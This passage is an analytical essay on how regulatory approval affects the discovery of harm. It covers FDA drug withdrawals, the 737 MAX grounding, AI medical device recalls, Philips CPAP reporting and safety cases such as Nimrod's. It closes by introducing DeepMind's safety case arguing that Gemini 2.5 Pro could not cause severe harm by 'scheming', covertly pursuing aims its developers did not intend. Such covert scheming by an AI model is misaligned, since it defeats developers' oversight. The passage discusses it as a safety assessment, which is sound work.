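If people are reluctant to undo their own decisions, one remedy is to let someone else review them. The FDA faced this proposal after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Two months later, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told the Senate that the division that approves a drug comes to regard it as its own child and becomes the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers. His office could study harms and make recommendations, but the approving division decided what to do about them. In 2005, Senators Chuck Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a separate centre within the FDA with its own power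 to act on drugs already on sale, but Congress did not pass their bill.

The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine to examine the whole system, and the institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), agreed with much of Graham's diagnosis. It described an imbalance of authority and resources between the two offices and tension between their staff. But it did not recommend splitting them up. It proposed that safety staff join the review of each new drug from the start, and that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval. It also wanted the head of the FDA to have a fixed six-year term, which would give the agency some protection from political pressure. (Leaver's result suggests that a secure term might also make an official less afraid of complaints.)

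The argument against giving safety decisions to a separate office is that they also require knowledge of a drug's benefits. An office that sees only reports of injury will tend to remove drugs that help more people than they hurt. The staff who approved a drug also know where its evidence was weak, which a new office would have to learn from the files. Separation could also make approvals more careless if the people granting them no longer had to deal with the consequences. Europe has adopted a compromise. Since 2012, the European Medicines Agency has had a safety committee that makes recommendations about drugs in use, but its recommendations on drugs approved for the whole EU generally go through the committee that assesses new drugs.

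Both sides can find support in the MAX case. The office that reviewed the certification of MCAS after the Lion Air crash had also overseen that certification, and its draft found nothing that required correction, as Graham would have predicted. After the second crash, however, the engineers closest to the original approval wanted to reverse it. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, engineers in the certification office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the aircraft because the two crashes looked similar. Other data suggested that the crashes might have had different causes, and senior officials chose to wait. Moving the decision from the certification office to someone more distant might have made no difference, or made things worse.

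The United States already has an independent body that investigates air accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board, but it can only make recommendations. The FAA decides whether to ground an aircraft. An outside investigator is perhaps most useful for exposing a regulator's internal disagreements. The inspector general did this again after an engine safety device filled two 737 MAX aircraft with smoke in 2023. One FAA team had recommended that all operators temporarily change their take-off procedures, but others in the agency disagreed. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports the inspector general's conclusion that the FAA should do more.

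### The burden of proof and the maker's data

Before an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer has to show that it meets the rules. After certification, the aircraft can keep flying unless the regulator finds enough evidence to ground it. On 11 March 2019, the day after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA still wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, and told other countries that it had not received data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". The regulators that grounded the MAX that week had no better data, but they wanted evidence that it was safe before they let it fly.

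This explanation fits the events of March 2019 best. Some regulators must by law prove their case before they can withdraw an approval, but the FAA did not have to. Its administrator has wide discretion to ground an aircraft, and the National Academies note that there is no numerical threshold for doing so and think there should not be one. The FAA had imposed this burden of proof on itself because it saw itself as a "data-driven" agency. The foreign regulators may have acted sooner because they had less at stake rather than because they were wiser. They had fewer of the aircraft to worry about and no Boeing factories at home, and grounding the MAX reflected less on them because most had relied largely on the FAA's original assessment.

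The FAA's demand for data delayed its own analysis. In March 2019 an engineer drafted a calculation that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the relevant FAA standard. The agency did not complete it because it lacked detailed flight data, according to the inspector general's report as quoted by Airlinerwatch (2023). The FAA told FlightGlobal that it completed a risk analysis on 12 March, which supported the grounding the next day. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different documents, which is possible.

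A regulator that insists on data gives a lot of power to whoever holds it. The National Academies found that manufacturers could decide whether to release underlying data for a risk analysis, and the National Academies recommended formal agreements to guarantee access. At each important stage of the MAX case, the FAA was relying on Boeing. The date for the fix depended on Boeing's progress, and the interim risk depended on that date. Boeing had the simulator result that cast doubt on the assumption about pilots. The evidence that finally persuaded Bahrami came in a call with Boeing. (By his account, the company then asked what he was going to do.)

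It is hard to know how much full disclosure would have helped. One slow response in a simulator six years earlier might not have changed the estimate much. When congressional staff asked Bahrami whether the problems found after Lion Air had raised serious red flags for him, he said no, because the flight deck's design relied on pilots to intervene. Someone who believed that could have blamed a slow response on the pilot. Data from the manufacturer would have helped most if the FAA had first decided what result would change its mind.

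### Disruption to users

The longer a product has been in use, the more people its removal will disrupt. By March 2019, 59 airlines were flying the MAX. American carriers had 74 of them, with schedules, crews and passengers already committed. Each delivery after the Lion Air crash made a grounding more expensive, which gave regulators more reason to delay one.

Officially, the cost to airlines should not have influenced the decision on the MAX. The safety manual that the FAA's Seattle office issued in 2021 says the agency does not generally assess economic loss directly, though it sometimes considers "loss of public confidence" in the industry or in the FAA. There is no direct evidence that the cost influenced the decision, but officials almost certainly knew about it.

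The FAA had acted much faster in January 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 nine days after a battery fire on a parked aircraft in Boston. A second battery had just failed on a flight in Japan, and nobody had died. The 787 was a new Boeing aircraft that the FAA had certified itself, and Bahrami ran the FAA directorate responsible for large airliners at the time, so reputation and capture don't always make the agency slow. Some of the difference may be that grounding the 787 caused less disruption, because airlines had only about 50 of them. But there was also no procedure that pilots could follow to make a burning battery safe. With the MAX, the FAA could respond to the danger by issuing a directive instead of grounding the aircraft.

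Partial remedies are often the right choice, and regulators would be more dangerous if they could only ban products or ignore them. But after issuing a partial remedy, a regulator may stop looking for further evidence. After the directive, the FAA could have asked for simulator tests with ordinary airline crews, which would have checked the 1-in-100 assumption within weeks. It could also have halted deliveries until Boeing had fixed the software, which would have kept more people from being put at risk without disrupting existing schedules. HSToday reports that in 2023 the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as groundings and revise the risk handbook, and that the agency agreed. According to AVweb, the review also found that the FAA still lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations.

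### When slowness is justified

Regulators receive many warnings about safe products. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 safe products and 20 dangerous ones, and its monitoring raises an alarm for 5% of the safe products and 80% of the dangerous ones. It will get 50 false alarms and 16 true ones. If it withdrew every product that set off an alarm, it would remove about three safe products for every dangerous one. A regulator that investigates before it acts will sometimes look slow, and some people may be hurt in the meantime, but investigating first could still be the better policy.

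Regulators can restrict a drug over a risk that later evidence doesn't confirm, as the FDA did with the diabetes drug Avandia. In 2007 a combined analysis of many trials linked Avandia to heart attacks, and in 2010 the FDA restricted it so tightly that few patients could get it. Researchers then re-examined the results of a large trial and found no increase in heart attacks. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, but by then nearly all patients had moved to other drugs. The restrictions probably did only modest harm because other treatments were available. They would have done much more if Avandia had been some patients' only option.

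How sure a regulator needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous, H the harm from leaving a dangerous product in use, and B the benefit lost by suspending a safe one. Suspension is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which is the same as:

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If withdrawing a safe product is as bad as leaving a dangerous one in use, the regulator should wait until the product is more likely than not to be dangerous. If leaving a dangerous product in use is 19 times worse, the regulator should act once the probability of danger reaches 5%. The threshold is lower for a short suspension than for a permanent ban, because less benefit is lost, and lower still if users have a good substitute.

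This reasoning can justify three days of hesitation in March 2019 only if grounding the MAX for those days would have been very disruptive, which is doubtful because airlines could have moved many passengers to other aircraft. It is a weaker justification for the previous four months. By 7 November the FAA knew that the defect was real. It could still have been wrong only about how often crews would fail to cope, and it had ways to find out while the aircraft kept flying.

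## Whether approval slows or speeds the discovery of harm

OxyContin, the Grenfell cladding and the 737 MAX show how an approval can delay the recognition of harm. They can't show how often this happens, because they are famous for having gone wrong. When a nurse notices a drug's rare side effect soon after launch and the regulator corrects the label within months, nobody holds an inquiry. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened with the same product if it had not been approved. If Britain had had no certificates for cladding, architects might have demanded the fire tests, or they might have bought the same panels based on a brochure.

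Studies of hundreds of products at a time avoid the bias towards disasters. Few of them supply the missing comparison.

### Withdrawals and warnings

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, listed drugs that at least one country had withdrawn by 2013 and looked up when the first report of each reaction appeared. In half the cases, at least six years passed between that report and the first withdrawal anywhere. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

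First reports of harm have been arriving sooner. The median time from launch was eight years for all the drugs, but four for those launched after 1960. Yet drugs with quicker reports were not withdrawn any faster after those reports, which suggests that much of the delay came after the first report. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of proving that a drug caused a reaction. In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand was case reports, so some of the delay was probably reasonable caution.

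The study is also biased in favor of recent regulators. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if some country had withdrawn it by 2013, so recent drugs with long delays are missing. Withdrawal is also rare, affecting less than 2% of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011.

Warnings are much more common than withdrawals. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had a safety event, which the researchers defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, whereas most of the main trials behind FDA approvals follow patients for six months or less, according to The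 Hospitalist.

People cite the 32% both as proof that the FDA approves unsafe drugs and as proof that it keeps watching them. The figure can't distinguish between the two, because it combines two unknown quantities:

safety events per year = hidden harms × share of them that somebody finds and acts on each year

A regulator that records few safety events may have approved safe drugs, or it may have stopped looking for harm. Ten hidden harms, each with a 20% chance of discovery per year, produce an average of two safety events in the first year, and so do five hidden harms with a 40% chance each.

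A 2007 change in the law allows a slightly better test. Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies after approval and to order label changes if a company would not agree to them. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 164 drugs approved before the change took effect with 396 approved after it. After adjustment for differences between the drugs, the time to the first safety action was 0.40 times as long for those approved after the change (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.07). The researchers correctly report that this difference was not significant, but the interval is compatible with anything from an 85% cut in the delay to a 7% increase, so the study is not good evidence that the law failed.

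Among drugs that had a safety action within five years of approval, the median time from approval to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* notes that the researchers did not design the study to establish causes. The FDA was also approving more drugs on less evidence in the later period, and such drugs have more harms left to discover soon after approval.

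The share of drugs with a safety action also depends heavily on how the term is defined. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 69% of 52 cancer drugs had one, after a median of 2.2 years, but most of those actions were ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings. Under Doernberg's narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would count, compared with 23% of the drugs in Doernberg's sample.

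### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of faster decisions. The agency commits to deciding 90% of applications by a deadline, now ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. Daniel Carpenter noticed that approvals cluster in the weeks before the deadline. He and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in those weeks later had more safety problems.

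The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter and colleagues' data. Carpenter conceded some, said that the FDA's own records had errors too, and published corrected figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Only about a dozen drugs in each group had these outcomes, but Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in a partly different set of drugs, with 1.9 times as many safety events among the near-deadline approvals.

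This is evidence about the quality of approvals, not evidence that approvals delay the discovery of harm, as some commentators claim. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) say explicitly in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that they are measuring the quality of the FDA's decisions. They suspect that the rush cuts short the late discussions about labelling and managing risks. If anything, a high rate of later warnings means that people did discover the harms.

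The finding still matters for trust, because a doctor can't tell from a drug's label whether the FDA finished its review with months to spare or in the last week. If she trusts the two kinds of approval equally, she will place too much trust in one of them.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Software that reads scans or heart rhythms usually reaches the American market through 510(k) clearance, which relies on comparison with an older device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, often more than once, most commonly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

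AI devices are more likely to be recalled in their first year on the market than in any of the next four. When the researchers allowed for each device's time on the market, 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year and about 1.2% in each of the next four. This adjustment matters because many AI devices are new, so any recalls they have had would be early ones, as with the recent drugs in Onakpoya's study.

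Early recalls could mean that hospitals spot software faults quickly, but a test on patients' data would probably have revealed at least some of those faults before clearance, since devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. After adjustment for other features of the devices, the link between clinical evidence and recalls became weak and uncertain, partly because only 43 devices had been recalled.

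The researchers searched the FDA's database of incident reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device. They found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but about half the recalls seem to have begun with something other than a public report, perhaps the manufacturer's own testing.

Incident reports may be a poor guide to what goes wrong with AI devices. When a program misses a tumour, the radiologist who relied on it misses it too, and nobody has an incident to report until the patient returns. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions whether the FDA's reporting system captures problems specific to AI. The number of cleared devices has reached 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

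### How approval can speed discovery

Suppose a stimulant causes a stroke in one user in 50,000. Strokes also have other causes, and no doctor will see enough of these cases to suspect the stimulant. Detecting the harm requires collecting cases from across the country and comparing them with the number of people who took the product. For an approved medicine, most of the system for doing this exists before the first patient takes it.

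Manufacturers are legally required to tell the regulator about harms reported to them. Device makers alone sent the FDA 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022, 71% of them within the 30-day limit, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Pharmacies and insurers record who received a prescription drug, and registries record who received an implant, so researchers can turn a count of injuries into a rate. The label lists known reactions, so a doctor can recognise one that isn't on it.

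Approval also gives the regulator its best chance to demand research, because the company wants its drug approved. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 88% of the 110 new drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one required study. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs with such a requirement had their first safety action in about a third of the time it took for other drugs (a time ratio of 0.35). The FDA presumably asks for studies of the drugs that worry it most, so the studies don't account for all of that difference.

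Japan requires companies to list a drug's known and suspected risks and plan how to investigate them. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* tracked these lists for eight years after approval. They began with 155 known risks and 119 suspected ones. By the end, companies had confirmed 14 of the suspected risks and added 29 known risks that had not been on the lists. About a third of the newly established risks were therefore ones that companies had already committed to watching, so in those cases approval kept the suspected risk in view instead of hiding it.

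Many African countries license imported drugs on the strength of assessments made elsewhere, and Onakpoya and colleagues cite an estimate that only 4% of African countries have even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. African countries withdrew far fewer harmful drugs than countries on other continents did, and usually took longer to do so. Poverty explains some of this, since a country with few doctors and few alternative drugs will be slower to notice harm and more reluctant to lose a treatment. But the pattern is also what we would expect if approval without monitoring protects people poorly.

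Mandatory studies also have limits. South Korea routinely required them, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24. None had a comparison group, so they could not establish whether the drug had caused the reactions they recorded. Several concluded only that the drug behaved as expected.

### Products sold without approval

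Dietary supplements are the obvious comparison, because a huge number of Americans take them and the FDA does not approve them. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded herbal and non-prescription products, so their figures can't be used for this comparison. The history of ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, gives some idea of the difference.

In the 1990s supplement makers did not have to tell the FDA about injuries. The agency proposed limiting the dose of ephedra in 1997, but dropped the proposal in 2000 after GAO concluded that the evidence, largely a few case reports, was too weak. Throughout this period Metabolife, a leading seller, had been receiving complaints from customers. It handed over more than 13,000 of them in August 2002, and the FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004.

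The ephedra ban came seven years after the proposal, compared with a median of three years from first report to withdrawal for prescription drugs launched after 1960. But ephedra is another famous case, open to the same objection as OxyContin. Estimates of reporting rates are more general. In 2001 the inspector general of the US health department cited a study suggesting that the FDA received reports of fewer than 1% of adverse reactions to supplements. A review of 37 studies found that typically about 6% of adverse reactions to medicines were reported. Both figures are rough, but a sixfold difference is larger than any plausible effect of complacency on reporting.

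A government can require companies to report harm without approving their products, so the gap does not show that approval itself helps. The United States did this in December 2007, when it began requiring supplement makers to pass on reports of serious reactions, though supplements still needed no approval. From January to October 2008, the FDA received 948 reports about supplements, compared with 298 in the same months of 2007, according to GAO. A reporting duty may therefore provide much of what approval contributes to the discovery of harm, without whatever false confidence approval brings.

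The closest thing to an experiment on approval comes from medical devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and it sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared device types before and after such moves. Some went from Class III, which requires the most demanding review, to Class II, which usually requires only 510(k) clearance. Others went from Class II to Class I, where most devices need no review.

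After devices moved from Class III to Class II, safety results were mixed, and some kinds of adverse event increased. Deaths and hospitalisations fell sharply after devices moved from Class II to Class I. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2023), Rogers argues that firms take more care when they lose the protection that federal review gives them in court.

Rogers's explanation fits poorly with the law. Since *Riegel*, Class III devices that went through full review have had the strongest protection from lawsuits, while *Lohr* left makers of 510(k) devices with little. By this explanation, safety should therefore have improved most when devices moved out of Class III, but the improvement came when devices moved out of Class II.

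Rogers's measure of harm is also a problem, because he counted injuries using the reports that the FDA receives. Fiedler, who discussed the work at a Federal Trade Commission event, raised the possibility that the results reflect changes in which reports the database includes. A more basic problem for judging the speed of discovery is that reports would fall if devices became safer, but also if doctors stopped reporting. Rogers's slides show that the result held when he divided the reports by the number of procedures, but this corrects for how often people use a device, not for how often they report harm.

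### The Philips breathing machines

The advantages of approval depend on people, mostly manufacturers in the case of devices, passing on what they know. Philips sold millions of breathing machines in the United States with FDA clearance. Many were CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeper's throat open. Philips had lined the machines with foam to make them quieter, but the foam could break down in heat and humidity and send particles and fumes into the user's lungs. Philips told the FDA about the problem in April 2021 and announced a recall in June.

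In the ten years before that, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none of which mentioned an injury, according to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). But ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found in 2023 that Philips had received more than 3,700 other complaints about the recalled machines that it submitted late, often by years. Philips said that it had not originally thought these complaints needed reporting, and that it submitted them "out of an abundance of caution".

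The FDA could still have noticed a problem. Besides the 30 reports, ProPublica found hundreds of others from Philips about the machines, scores of which mentioned contamination. One described a "black powder substance" inside a ventilator. In 2014 the FDA co-hosted a meeting where speakers discussed how materials inside ventilators could contaminate the air. The agency issued no alert to doctors or patients until the recall. The FDA says that contamination can come from outside a machine, and that the reports about foam did not describe harm to patients.

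A duty to report achieves little if the recipient can't tell which reports matter, and 30 reports are hard to pick out among millions. The FDA received about 3 million device reports in 2022, nearly 30 times as many as in 2005. Around 2010 it had about 20 people to read such reports, and a former analyst told ProPublica that "a huge number of reports weren't read". The FDA says it reads all complaints, but did not say when it had reviewed these 30.

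Between April 2021 and September 2023 the FDA received more than 116,000 further reports, including 561 of deaths. These figures don't measure how much harm had gone unreported over ten years. HomeCare notes that complaints rose steeply after Philips spoke publicly about the danger. Many of the millions of users would develop cancer or pneumonia whatever machine they used, and the FDA warns that such reports can't usually establish a cause. Philips maintains that the machines are unlikely to do "appreciable harm". The surge does show how strongly reporting depends on suspicion, since tens of thousands of people reported symptoms such as a cough only once they had reason to connect them with their machine.

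Other manufacturers besides Philips also delayed reports. Over the period that the BMJ study covered, manufacturers sent 9% of all device reports more than 180 days after learning of the event. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so this difference may reflect the habits of a few firms rather than a tendency for makers of the most thoroughly reviewed devices to feel safest in delaying.

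The number of people using a device may also be unknown. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* examined reports on magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children with curved spines. It counted 1,016 adverse events, but the number of children with the rods was not available from the manufacturer. The paper estimated 6,000, half of which was its own extrapolation, and arrived at about one event for every six children. Many health workers also don't report the events they see. In surveys pooled by *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health workers had come across a device-related adverse event, but only about 17% had ever reported one.

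### Comparisons that could settle the question

To find out whether approval speeds or slows the discovery of harm, researchers need a product that people use both with and without approval, and a count of injuries from a source other than incident reports, such as hospital records. Dividing the number of incident reports by this count would give the share of harm that people notice and report, which is the quantity in dispute.

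Some products have a different status in different countries. Melatonin, a sleep aid, is a prescription medicine in Britain and a dietary supplement in the United States. Simply comparing the two countries would mislead, because their doctors, insurers and reporting forms also differ. A second product with the same status in both countries can correct for those differences. The figures below are invented.

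| Reports per 100 actual injuries | Britain | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin (medicine in Britain, supplement in the US) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Ibuprofen (medicine in both) | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Britain reports twice as large a share of injuries from ibuprofen, so a factor of 2 is due to the country. The remaining factor of 2 (4 ÷ 2) would be the effect of melatonin's status as a medicine. That effect would combine any loss of watchfulness with the gains from prescriptions and reporting duties, so it would not show whether trust in the approval had done any damage.

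Existing data on withdrawals can't replace such a study. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 39% of the drugs they studied were withdrawn in only one country, but they did not know in which other countries each drug had been on sale. Also, once one regulator announces a danger, doctors everywhere can read about it, so the date on which a second country recognises the harm is weak evidence of how quickly its own system would have found it. Reporting rates before the first announcement would be more useful.

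Rogers's device types could be studied again in the same way. Insurance claims record many of the injuries that bring patients back to hospital, whether or not anyone blames the device. If reports fell after a type of device moved to Class I but injuries in the claims did not, the end of FDA review would have made harm harder to see. If injuries fell too, the devices became safer.

Isolating the effect of trust would require changing people's beliefs about the approval while keeping the approval and the surveillance the same. A regulator could do this cheaply with a new drug by choosing half of the country's clinics at random and sending them a short statement of what the trials had not covered, such as use beyond six months or by patients over 75. Every clinic would have the same drug, label and duty to report. If the clinics with the statement reported a larger share of the injuries that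 appeared in hospital records, the other clinics had been missing injuries because they trusted the approval too much.

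## Safety cases and how they can mislead

A list of what the trials left out would show a doctor what the evidence for an approval doesn't cover. A safety case should do this for a whole system, because the company has to set out its reasoning as well as its conclusion, whereas the architects at Grenfell Tower had only a conclusion.

Safety cases spread through British industry in response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Some AI companies now write them for their models. In one well-documented instance, a safety case gave false assurance and 14 people died.

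### How a safety case is built

Hawkins, an engineer at the University of York, gives the example of a safety case whose top-level claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Nobody can test that claim until the writer has defined its terms, so Hawkins defines the pump by one design document and "routine use" by the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means the maker has reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable.

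The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence. In this case, the argument is that the pump is adequately safe if its maker has dealt with each credible hazard. The maker's log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection caused by the pump. The top-level claim therefore splits into three smaller claims, one for each hazard. Engineers keep splitting claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test result, to support directly.

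A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in the argument. Suppose the evidence on low blood sugar is a laboratory test in which the pump never gave an overdose. A hospital's record of an overdose from the same model would rebut the claim. If the laboratory had tested an older version of the software, the claim might still be true, but the test would no longer support it. Engineers call this an undercutting defeater, and it is easy to miss because nothing has visibly gone wrong. The Reynobond certificate had one, since the British fire tests behind it used a fire-retardant version of the panel.

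Small doubts also add up. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure of each of the three hazard claims and 90% sure that the list of hazards is complete. If these doubts are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

A reader who finds each part convincing may not realise that there is nearly one chance in four of a mistake somewhere. A mistake would mean that the maker had not shown the pump to be safe, though it might still be safe. The list of hazards deserves particular suspicion, because if the battery could catch fire and nobody had thought of it, all three smaller claims could be true and the pump could still be unsafe.

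### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet 18 months earlier. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

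According to the inquiry, the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was evidence of safety, but it came from a younger fleet. By the early 2000s the aircraft were ageing and flying more often, and the RAF had become used to fuel leaks.

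The claim of safety also went well beyond the evidence. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks "were not closed off or mitigated properly", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence signed off the work during a PowerPoint presentation. The inquiry found that BAE had not disclosed at the handover how many hazards it was leaving open, which falsely reassured the ministry and its independent adviser, QinetiQ. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had followed its own procedures.

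No one kept the Nimrod safety case up to date or made much use of it. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for older military aircraft described the aircraft as they were designed, ignoring wear and repairs, and then sat on shelves. The engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing theirs, and very few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave believes that documents like this "lulled people into a sense of false security". This applies to the officials who managed the fleet. They believed that BAE had worked through the hazards, so they had less reason to ask about the pipe. It can't apply to most of the engineers at Kinloss, because they had never heard of the document.

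The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. It is harder to say whether the bad one left the crew worse off than having none, because nobody had dealt with the danger in the previous 30 years either.

Many of the criticisms had been made before. Haddon-Cave pointed out that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that outside consultants wrote too many safety cases. One witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

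Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and write them in-house, with help from front-line maintainers. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

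Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method itself. In her slides on *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she points out that people can always find an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. The reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes or wants to prove. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is. Leveson therefore rejects arguments for safety as a basis for certification.

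She prefers to start from a possible accident and work out what could cause it. She describes a study in which assessors who were not advocates for an American missile defence system looked for ways it might launch a missile by mistake. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. A team writing a safety case could have found the same scenarios, but it would have had less reason to look for them.

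Leveson overstates what the Nimrod inquiry found, however. Her slides assign "primary responsibility" for the accident to the use of safety cases. But Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven factors that combined over three decades, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha and later helped to design Australia's offshore safety authority, replied to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says that this is why Britain and Australia have their regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. He adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since a company can follow all of them and wrongly conclude that it is safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that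 accident rates were much higher in some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, saying that she gave no source and that the North Sea figures do not support it.

Wilkinson's answer works only where the regulator is strong. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, who did not stop it. A regulator that can find the flaws in a weak argument could presumably also find them in weak test results, so it is unclear how much credit the safety case deserves. Wilkinson does cite a 2003 review of the British offshore rules, which found good evidence that safety cases helped companies identify hazards. For some companies, it was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically.

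Some practitioners doubt that "bias" is the right word. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an email discussion among safety engineers, White (2014) wrote that anyone who starts a safety case intends to argue that the system is safe, and asked whether that amounts to bias. Barristers also set out to argue for their clients, but in court another barrister argues the other side. Squair (2014), in a thread titled *NYTimes*, wanted safety cases to face similar opposition. He would trust them more if they had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if the writers had to argue that the system was unsafe.

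Supporters and critics of safety cases both have little data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method in *Safety Cases*, but they describe the evidence for its value as poor and accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews. They argue that safety cases should be compared with the alternatives, which nobody has tested properly either. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

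Hawkins proposes that the writers look for defeaters after each layer of the argument, before they start the next, and that independent reviewers examine the result later. This should catch some mistakes while they are still easy to fix. But it asks people to argue against their own work, which Leveson thinks they do badly.

### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute took up safety cases from about 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, think these organisations adopted the name but not enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and it can change what they build. Most AI safety cases cover only whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with jet engines, which are safe because of decisions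 engineers made throughout development, not just because they passed the final tests. They warn of a return to "paper safety", a phrase Haddon-Cave used about the Nimrod.

Google DeepMind published one of the most detailed examples in May 2025. It concerned "scheming", in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model, could not cause severe harm by scheming when its own staff used it.

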